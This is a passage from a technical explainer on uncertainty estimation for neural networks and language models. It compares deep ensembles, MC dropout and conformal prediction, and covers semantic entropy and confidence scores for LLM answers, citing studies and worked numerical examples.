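Wild and colleagues also designed ensembles that do converge to a well-defined target, by adding either noise to the training or a term that pushes members apart. Neither version consistently beat plain ensembles on eight regression datasets, probably because an ensemble has far fewer members than the loss landscape has minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima, 16 of 20 members each had a minimum to themselves, and the added noise or term only moved them around near it.

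Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, give deep ensembles a Bayesian interpretation by using the training data to choose the prior. If any prior is acceptable, the one that makes the training data most probable puts all its weight on the best-fitting networks. Since these networks all fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. An ensemble of M best-fitting networks is then an exact posterior, provided that training finds the best fit. But by the same proof, a prior with all its weight on one of those networks is equally optimal, and it would imply no epistemic uncertainty. The result therefore doesn't show that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are good. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues say that such priors may be too strong.

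The practical case for plain ensembles holds however this dispute is resolved. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compared them, in networks that predict from tables of data, with Bayesian methods that explore the area around a single solution. Plain ensembles achieved most of the attainable gain with the same amount of computation per prediction and fewer settings to tune.

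### Whether one larger network would do as well

The ImageNet results compare five networks with one network of the same size, so the ensemble takes five times as much computation. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single larger network could provide the same benefits. They trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three architectures on ImageNet, and added more than 200 networks from earlier studies. They tested these on ordinary images and on shifted ones, such as photographs from other sources and artificially corrupted copies.

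Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but each member was also less certain about them. When Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on ordinary and shifted images. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little to the members' own softmax outputs as a sign that an image was unfamiliar.

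They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single ResNet-18 four times as wide. Both models had a Brier score of about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both also improved on a standard single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same baseline, but control comparisons between two equally good ensembles, or two equally good single networks, gave similar correlations.

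Across all the networks, performance on ordinary images predicted performance on shifted ones, and the ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. For accuracy, the coefficients of the two trend lines differed by at most 1%. MC dropout and ensembles of mixed architectures gave no extra robustness either.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give a mathematical version of this result. They study models in which only the last layer learns and the earlier ones stay random. When such models have more random features than training examples, and so can fit the data exactly, an infinite ensemble of them makes the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members equals the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the wide model's. The variance therefore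 measures how much the prediction would change with a larger model, rather than how much the model would learn from more data. Dern and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern in fully trained networks.

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that, with a large enough memory budget, several thinner networks do better than one wide network of the same total size. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard, though for detecting unfamiliar inputs they rate some less computationally demanding methods, which measure an input's distance from the training data, just as highly. The objection mainly undermines the claim that disagreement contains information no single network could provide.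 A fair test of an ensemble's flags therefore compares the ensemble with a larger single network as well as with one of its members.

### Errors that all the members share

In the letter experiment, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. They had all learned from the same digits that a vertical stroke is a 1, and different random starting weights could not correct this. An error in the training data has the same effect. If the only training document about Matija Radović said he played 15 games instead of 25, five networks could all answer 15 with high probability and almost no disagreement.

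For a numerical answer, the expected squared error of the ensemble's average prediction, leaving aside noise in the data, is

expected squared error = bias² + variance / M

The bias is the error that would remain with infinitely many members. It comes from what the members share, including the training data, the architecture and the loss. Adding members reduces the variance term but not the bias. The spread of their predictions estimates the variance and contains no information about the bias.

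Agreement among networks would be strong evidence that a label is correct if their errors were independent. Suppose five networks each label 90% of images correctly, choosing from ten labels, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. All five would choose the same wrong label for only about one image in 650 million, and any two would disagree on 18.9% of images. Fort and colleagues calculated an upper limit on disagreement this way and found that even networks trained from separate starting points disagreed less often.

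A modest number of shared errors can defeat a flag based on disagreement. Suppose instead that all five networks give the same wrong label to 5% of images and make independent errors on the rest, so that each is still right on 90% of all images (invented numbers). A majority vote is wrong on about 5% of images, nearly all of them shared errors. If a user flags every image on which the networks differ, the acceptance rate is 78% and the selective risk is 6.5%, which is worse than with no flags because the vote would have labelled almost all the flagged images correctly. With 50 networks and the same rule, the selective risk would be 44%, because at least one network would differ on most of the images that the vote gets right, while all 50 would still agree on every shared error.

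## Choosing and combining the three methods

Since conformal prediction needs a score from another method, the main choice is between dropout and an ensemble. The table compares all three methods for an ordinary classifier, with T dropout passes or an ensemble of M networks. In the conformal column, the score comes from a single network's softmax output.

| | Conformal prediction | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
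|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Average coverage of at least 1 − α | None | None |
| Main assumption | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Random masks on one network give a useful spread | Networks from different starts disagree where they are likely to be wrong |
| Held-out labels | Yes, ideally about 1,000 | Only for tuning and for choosing a threshold | Only for tuning and for choosing a threshold |
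| Training | Nothing beyond the original network | One network, with dropout | M networks |
| Cost per prediction | One pass | T passes | M passes |
| Memory | One network and one threshold | One network | M networks |
| Response to an unfamiliar input | Depends entirely on the score | Spread may grow or stay flat | Disagreement usually grows, but the members can share an error |

After training, an ensemble can need less computation per prediction than dropout. Five networks need five passes, half as many as dropout with ten, but they take five times the memory.

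### Tests on corrupted and unfamiliar data

The best-known comparison of dropout and ensembles was made under distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies of the test photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. They ran 128 dropout passes per image and used ten networks in each ensemble.

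The table gives the expected calibration error. A quarter of the 80 corrupted versions had an error below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 16.4% |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 2.2% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 12.9% |
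| MC dropout | 2.1% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 10.9% |
| MC dropout, last layer only | 6.9% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

At the lower quartile, dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's calibration error was about a third smaller than dropout's on CIFAR-10 and half as large on ImageNet. A calibration test on ordinary data would not have shown this difference. Using dropout only in the last layer, which saves most of the computation, was no better than a single network on CIFAR-10.

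Better calibration did not always mean better predictions. On ImageNet, dropout's median Brier score was 0.754, slightly worse than the single network's 0.733. The ensemble had the best score, 0.667.

Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensemble did better because it was larger. They doubled the number of filters in each layer of a single network, and it was no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. But doubling the filters gives only about four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many. Abe and colleagues later matched an ensemble of four with one network four times as wide, so the earlier test doesn't rule out size as the explanation.

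Results on other kinds of data mostly favoured ensembles too. The researchers took a model that predicts ad clicks and replaced a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels, but dropout overtook them once the share passed 60%. Among text classifiers trained on ten newsgroup topics, only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about posts on ten other topics.

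The hardest test used DNA sequences. The classifiers learned ten classes of bacteria, then received sequences from those classes and from 60 they had not seen. Ensembles did best, but even the answers to which they assigned a probability of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time, so accepting only those answers would have meant a selective risk above 35%.

### Comparison with long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

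Dropout and ensembles both have Bayesian interpretations, so another test is how closely they match the exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialized chips to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer image classifier. Their CIFAR-10 run sampled 720 networks and took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They compared HMC's predictions with those of a 50-network ensemble and of mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent bell curve.

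| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Same top answer as HMC, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (one run against the others) | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

The ensemble came closer to HMC than the variational method did, although people often call ensembles the non-Bayesian alternative. On corrupted images, however, HMC was about six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble and no better than a single network. A method can therefore approximate the posterior well and still do badly when the data shift. Someone choosing a method to flag unreliable answers should test how well it catches errors on realistic data, rather than how closely it approximates the posterior.

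Izmailov and colleagues also used the top probability to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. The AUROC was 0.88 for HMC and 0.85 for the ensemble, but 0.99 for the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in terms of the network's internal features. When the house numbers were replaced with CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more like the training data, all three methods scored between 0.85 and 0.88. If the main concern is inputs completely unlike the training data, a separate detector may help more than additional networks.

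This study did not include dropout. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) compared dropout and ensembles with HMC on toy problems, and ensembles were consistently closer to HMC than dropout was, even with few networks. This fits the small-network experiments in which dropout's spread stayed too narrow between clusters of data.

### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add

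Recent work has not overturned the ranking of ensembles above dropout. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) still lists deep ensembles among the strongest baselines for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The newer comparisons also include conformal methods and measure the coverage of each method's intervals.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested methods on seven engineering datasets with no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. With no shift, all four conformal methods stayed close to their target, with coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset. Dropout, the deep ensemble and a Bayesian neural network averaged 96% coverage but fell as low as 92% on some datasets, so conformal calibration made coverage more consistent. Coverage fell under the soft shift and collapsed under the hard shift,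 where no method that answered every case met its target.

Conformal intervals can keep their coverage when the test data differ from the training data. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025), the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. Ordinary conformal intervals covered about 91% of the true values, against a target of 90%, while MC dropout's intervals were too narrow. But the guarantee extends to new structures only if the calibration cases are exchangeable with them. In *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, Zou and Liu (2024) found that ordinary split conformal prediction lost its coverage when the test data came from a new domain.

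When it is practical to train several networks, the evidence favours an ensemble of about five, since Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first five. Dropout makes more sense when the network already includes it and memory can hold only one network. For a language model, the choice also depends on how much access the user has to its weights.

### Conformal intervals from dropout or ensemble spread

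Neither dropout nor an ensemble guarantees that its spread has the right scale. When the answer is a number, conformal calibration corrects this if the scaled residual is the error divided by the standard deviation over the T passes or M networks. If the threshold for this ratio is 1.8, a prediction of 10 with a standard deviation of 2 has an interval from 6.4 to 13.6. With bell-shaped errors and a correct standard deviation, a 90% interval would need a threshold of 1.64, so 1.8 means the spread was slightly too small, and 6 would mean it was far too small.

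Combining conformal prediction with dropout or an ensemble guarantees average coverage, which dropout and ensembles don't do on their own. The intervals also adapt to each case, unlike those based on a plain residual. The coverage proof still applies because it allows any fixed scoring rule. With dropout, each case needs fresh masks, and the number of passes must be the same during calibration and use.

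Very small standard deviations can inflate the threshold. If the networks' average prediction is off by 1 and their standard deviation is 0.01, the ratio of error to standard deviation is 100. If more than a tenth of the calibration cases look like this, a 90% threshold becomes enormous, and so do most other intervals. Including the noise variance that the networks predict, as in the ensemble formula for total variance, usually prevents this. Angelopoulos and Bates also caution that a standard deviation need not be proportional to the quantiles of the errors. A user who changes the target from 90% to 99% therefore has to compute a new threshold instead of widening the intervals by the factor for a normal distribution.

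For a classifier, the user averages each class's probability over the passes or networks. The score is then one minus that average, or the APS score computed from the averaged probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates report that scoring candidates by a Bayesian model's predictive probability gives the smallest prediction sets on average for a given coverage, under technical assumptions that include averaging over the model's own prior.

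### Why the combination can still fail under shift

Calibration scales an ensemble's intervals using the usual ratio of error to spread, and a shift in the data can change that ratio. As an invented example, suppose errors follow a bell curve and triple in size under new conditions, while the ensemble's spread only doubles. Intervals that scale with the spread and were calibrated for 90% coverage would then cover 73% of true values, while fixed-width intervals calibrated the same way would cover only 42%. The wider spread helps a good deal but doesn't restore the guarantee.

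Conformal calibration can reduce coverage on shifted data. Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage*, studied image classifiers, including deep ensembles, with and without a conformal step. They suggest that the effect depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on the calibration data. An overconfident model's prediction sets are too small, so calibration enlarges them, which also increases coverage after a shift. An underconfident model's sets might have 96% coverage when the target is 90%, so calibration shrinks them, which removes some of the protection against a later shift.

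This matters for ensembles because the 50-network ensemble that Izmailov and colleagues tested was somewhat underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A user who expects a shift can build sets with and without the conformal step and keep every answer that appears in either. The conformal guarantee still holds, since adding answers can't lower coverage, but the larger sets lead to more flags.

### Calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately

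A single threshold or temperature adjusts all of an ensemble's uncertainty at once. But an ensemble may be too uncertain about familiar inputs and too confident about unfamiliar ones. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, address this with two constants. If f_m is the vector of logits from network m and f̄ is the average over the networks, the adjusted logits are

adjusted f_m = (f̄ + c₂ × (f_m − f̄)) / c₁

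The softmax then turns each network's adjusted logits into probabilities, which the ensemble averages. Raising c₁ above 1 makes every network less confident, which mainly increases the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, while raising c₂ above 1 moves the networks' predictions further apart and increases the epistemic part. JUCAL tries many pairs of constants and keeps the one with the lowest log-loss on a calibration set.

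Suppose two networks each choose between two answers, and the first answer's logit exceeds the second's by an average of 2 across the networks. On a familiar question the gaps are 2.2 and 1.8, and on an unfamiliar one they are 4 and 0.

| Question | Ensemble's probability before | After JUCAL with c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The ensemble becomes more confident on the familiar question and less confident on the unfamiliar one. Temperature scaling of the averaged prediction can't do this, because it moves both probabilities towards 0.5 or both away from it.

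Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on text classification, using ensembles of fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million weights. Compared with other calibration methods, it reduced log-loss by up to 15% and the average size of prediction sets by up to 20% at the same coverage. On most datasets, five networks with JUCAL also did better than 50 with temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction. Fitting the constants took a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

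JUCAL also improved the ranking of answers on most datasets, lowering the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. Smaller sets can save a lot of checking. If every set has one or two answers and a person checks the sets with two, reducing the average size from 1.2 to 1.1 halves the number of checks. Applying a temperature to each network before averaging also produced smaller sets, so some of these gains don't require the second constant.

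JUCAL alone doesn't guarantee coverage. A user who wants a guarantee can add a conformal step afterwards, with labelled cases that weren't used to choose c₁ and c₂. The experiments used rather large calibration sets. Heiss and colleagues leave chatbots, whose answers don't come from a fixed list of categories, to future work.

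## Scoring the uncertainty of free-text answers

A language model that answers in free text can produce endlessly many strings, and it splits its probability for a single fact among many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model always answers Paris but spreads its probability evenly over 20 such wordings, each wording gets only 0.05.

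Conformal prediction therefore needs a nonconformity score that works on text. Dropout and ensembles need a way to compare texts, because sentences can't be averaged the way probabilities can. All three methods also need a rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, which Liu and colleagues call a correctness function. The rule may measure word overlap with a reference answer, or a person or a second language model may compare the two. Errors in these judgments carry over into the thresholds and AUROCs computed from them.

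### Token probabilities

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

log p(answer) = Σ log p(token i | question, earlier tokens)

Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so long answers tend to look improbable regardless of their content. The usual correction, length normalization, divides the sum by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

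Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token answer states that a player played 15 games, and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the number and 0.99 to each other token. The whole answer has a probability of 0.18, but the length-normalized value, converted back to a probability, is 0.84.

Token entropy is calculated from the full distribution at each step, not just the chosen token's probability, and then averaged over the answer. It needs only one generation, but how well it works depends on the task. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.72 on grade-school maths problems and 0.52 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the maths problems, accepting only the half of the answers with the lowest uncertainty cut the error rate among accepted answers from 15.6% to 6.8%.

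### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial providers restrict access to token probabilities, but a user can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that these percentages were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities for the versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude available at the time, often with about half the calibration error.

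Results since then vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

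Smaller open models tend to state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per maths question from each of three such models. Fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. Training one of the models with a reward for calibration lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC, because the stated numbers moved closer to the average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones, much like forecaster A's constant 0.7. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering at high confidence in models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and finds that token entropy from a single pass separates right from wrong substantially better.

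P(True) is a compromise between the two kinds of score. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score.

### Sample agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, is the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping them by meaning.

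1. Sample M answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the sequence probabilities in each group and divide by the total, which gives P(c) for group c. If token probabilities aren't available, use the share of samples in each group instead. This is the discrete version.
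4. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose ten sampled answers give the number of games Matija Radović played, and seven of them give 25, two give 15 and one gives 30. The discrete version is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats. With ten samples, the score ranges from 0, when all are in one group, to 2.30, when each is in its own group. Without grouping, ten different wordings of "25 games" would also score 2.30.

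The 0.80 measures uncertainty about the question rather than confidence in the answer the user received. The share of samples that agree with an answer is more informative for deciding whether to flag it, and here that share is 0.7 for 25 and 0.1 for 30. Farquhar and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by judging an answer sampled with very little randomness, which will usually belong to the largest group.

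Grouping can also go wrong. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it gave the full date, 1 October 1998, in some samples and only the year in others. The procedure put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the share of samples in the largest group works as a calibrated probability. It did for base models, which have only learned to predict text. They attribute this to training, which should already have corrected any miscalibration that was easy to fix. If answers with 70% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its training loss by making every wording in the largest group slightly less likely. It can learn to do this only if it can predict its own answer before writing it, which is harder when a long chain of reasoning comes first. Calibration did break down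 with such reasoning, and also after instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning. Chatbots usually have such tuning, so 70% agreement among a chatbot's samples shouldn't be read as a 70% chance of being right.

The scores differ in the access and computation they need:

| Score | What the user needs | Generations per question |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized log-probability | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | 1 |
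| Token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives at each step | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1 |
| Sample agreement | Text and a way to compare answers | About 10 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities and a model to group answers | About 10 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text and a model to group answers | About 10 |

### The first large test of semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published the first large test of it in *Nature* a year later. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and maths word problems. They withheld the source passages that come with some of the questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. They used GPT-4 to compare each answer with the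 reference answer.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 pairs of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no training data.

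Longer texts need more steps. One test used 21 biographies written by GPT-4, split into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. The method takes 18 new answers per claim, but it ranked false claims above true ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

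Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

### What repeated sampling leaves out

All the samples in that test came from one model with fixed weights, and only the random seed varied. In terms of the earlier split of total entropy, they estimate the entropy of a single member's prediction. They can't measure disagreement between members, which requires different weights.

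Suppose a model gives the answer "15 games" a probability of 0.95. Taking 1,000 samples instead of ten estimates that probability more precisely, but doesn't show that another network, trained on the same data from different initial weights, would have answered "25 games". Dropout and ensembles vary the weights, so they can in principle detect such disagreement.

Researchers disagree about what to call the spread of one model's samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a form of epistemic uncertainty, while Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, treat it as aleatoric. Both views have some merit. A model that has learned little about a person often spreads its probability over many answers, so missing knowledge can show up in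 the samples, but it is not guaranteed to.

Hamidieh and colleagues also compared a model's answers with those of other models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it was still close to chance.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, the open model Gemma 3 27B consistently answered *The Gangster*, although the reference answer is *The Kentuckian*. Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong, and drawing more samples would not change that.

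Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors on trivia and science questions. They called an error consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more consistent errors. If this pattern continues, consistent errors will make up a growing share of mistakes.

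The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets, with each kind of error tested separately against correct answers.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

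Semantic entropy can do worse than chance at detecting consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples, because correct answers sometimes vary slightly between samples and so look more uncertain than the errors. The classifier did best, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Other models often don't share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a consistent error.

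Fine-tuning on human preferences can make a model repeat the same answer across samples more often. On 40% of the TruthfulQA questions in Liu's study, all ten samples fell into one group. Sampling-based scores are tied on those questions, so their AUROC is exactly 0.5, while token entropy still had 0.60. With Qwen3-14B, the share of such questions was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the fine-tuned one. It was only 5.5% for a fine-tuned Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral one, so users need to measure it for their own model. The share also depends on how the answers are grouped, and a looser grouping method raised the 40% to 79%.

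### Semantic entropy at strict error targets

A good average ranking doesn't guarantee that any threshold reaches a low error rate. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy, and 60 of their answers are wrong. Because the 400 are tied, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts them all, for a selective risk of 15%. Someone who has promised a 5% error rate can't meet that promise with this score except by flagging every answer.

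In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found this kind of floor in practice. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 1,000 questions from each of three question sets, drawing ten samples per question. On trivia, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.646 for length-normalized probability. But with Qwen3 4B, many wrong answers had zero entropy. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores couldn't bring the selective risk below 15% without flagging nearly every answer.

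To address this, they add a correctness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations just before the model starts to answer. The probe gave different scores to answers tied at zero entropy, and it lowered the floor for Ministral. For Qwen3 4B on trivia, combining the probe with semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910.

Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five of the 12 pairs of model and question set in the detailed results from Phillips and colleagues, although they describe the improvement as general. For Ministral on medical questions, the AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628. Each pair had only about 150 test questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The case for the probe is therefore strongest where a model often repeats its errors, which a user can check on labelled questions before adding the probe.

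### Separating phrasing, weights and sampling

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) computes semantic entropy in three ways, changing one thing at a time. It uses answers to five paraphrases of each question, answers from five versions of the model with different LoRA adapters (small sets of trained weight changes added to a frozen model), and five answers sampled from the unchanged model. The table gives the AUROC of each score for detecting wrong answers.

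| Questions and model | Paraphrases | LoRA adapters | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Trivia, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| Maths, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Maths, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, rewording the question revealed more of Gemma's errors than repeating it did. On these questions, changing the weights detected errors no better than chance, although in theory it should expose gaps in knowledge. This may be because the five adapters were too similar to give different answers. None of the scores worked well on maths problems. The main text and the appendix give different rules for counting an answer as correct, one based on word overlap and the other on two-way implication, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

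Taparia and colleagues suggest a different response to each source of uncertainty, such as asking the user to clarify when paraphrases lead to different answers and looking the fact up when the adapters disagree. Combining the scores from paraphrases and samples also worked well. On trivia questions, 83% of answers were wrong when both scores were high, though 17% were still wrong when both were low.

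## Setting conformal thresholds for language model answers

A user with labelled questions can turn any of the scores above into a conformal threshold, but the guarantee depends on the task. It concerns whether a set of options contains the right one for a multiple-choice question, and can concern whether every claim left in the text is true for a long answer. Limiting the error rate among answers that a user accepts without checking takes a different calculation, because neither guarantee covers it.

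### Prediction sets for multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions have a fixed list of possible answers, so the standard procedure works unchanged. The user prompts the model to answer with a letter, takes the logits of A, B, C and D at that position, and applies the softmax to those four numbers alone. An option's nonconformity score is one minus its probability. If the prediction set contains exactly one option, the user accepts that option. Otherwise, the user flags the question.

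Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested this on the open model LLaMA-13B with exam questions in 16 subjects from the MMLU benchmark. Because the model was sensitive to the exact prompt, they averaged its probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example. They calibrated each subject separately on a random half of its questions, sometimes only about 50, and repeated the split 100 times. The table gives the average number of options in a set for four of the subjects.

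| Subject | 90% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Coverage reached the target in every subject, but many of the sets were too large to be useful. If formal logic sets contain 3.7 of the four options on average, at most about one in ten can contain a single option, so the rule would flag nearly every question. In marketing, at most about half of the sets can contain a single option. The model's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 1% and 7%, so the large sets mostly reflect its limited accuracy. A more accurate model would have smaller sets at the same coverage.

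Set size still predicted errors well. In every subject, the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small, and accuracy on single-answer sets was well above overall accuracy. Coverage among single-answer sets was close to 90% in most subjects, but the conformal procedure does not guarantee this coverage, which may differ for other models or questions.

### Why 90% coverage does not limit selective risk

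As in the earlier example with 400 accepted answers, all the misses can fall among the unflagged answers. If 800 of 1,000 sets contain a single answer and all 100 misses are among them, 12.5% of the unflagged answers are wrong. In general, when the user accepts only single-answer sets,

selective risk ≤ miss rate / acceptance rate

If the miss rate and the acceptance rate are both 10%, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Misses tend to occur in small sets, because a larger set has more chances to include the right option, and a set of all four always includes it.

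Lowering the miss rate helps less than the formula predicts for a fixed acceptance rate. Limiting selective risk to 5% at an acceptance rate of 80% would require a miss rate of 4%. But lowering the miss rate from 10% to 4% makes the sets larger, so fewer of them contain a single answer and the acceptance rate falls below 80%.

### Sampling until the set is likely to contain a good answer

With free text, nobody can list all the candidates. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the prediction set by sampling and use the calibration data to decide when to stop:

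1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its length-normalized probability is too low, or if its wording is too similar to an answer already in the set.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set, such as the highest probability of any answer in it.
4. Stop once this score is high enough, or after 20 samples.

The rule for when to stop sampling answers has to be calibrated on questions with known answers, because real questions differ in difficulty and nobody knows the chance that a sample will be right for each one. If every sample had an independent 40% chance of being right, four samples would include a right answer 87% of the time and five samples 92% of the time, so a user who wanted 90% would stop at five.

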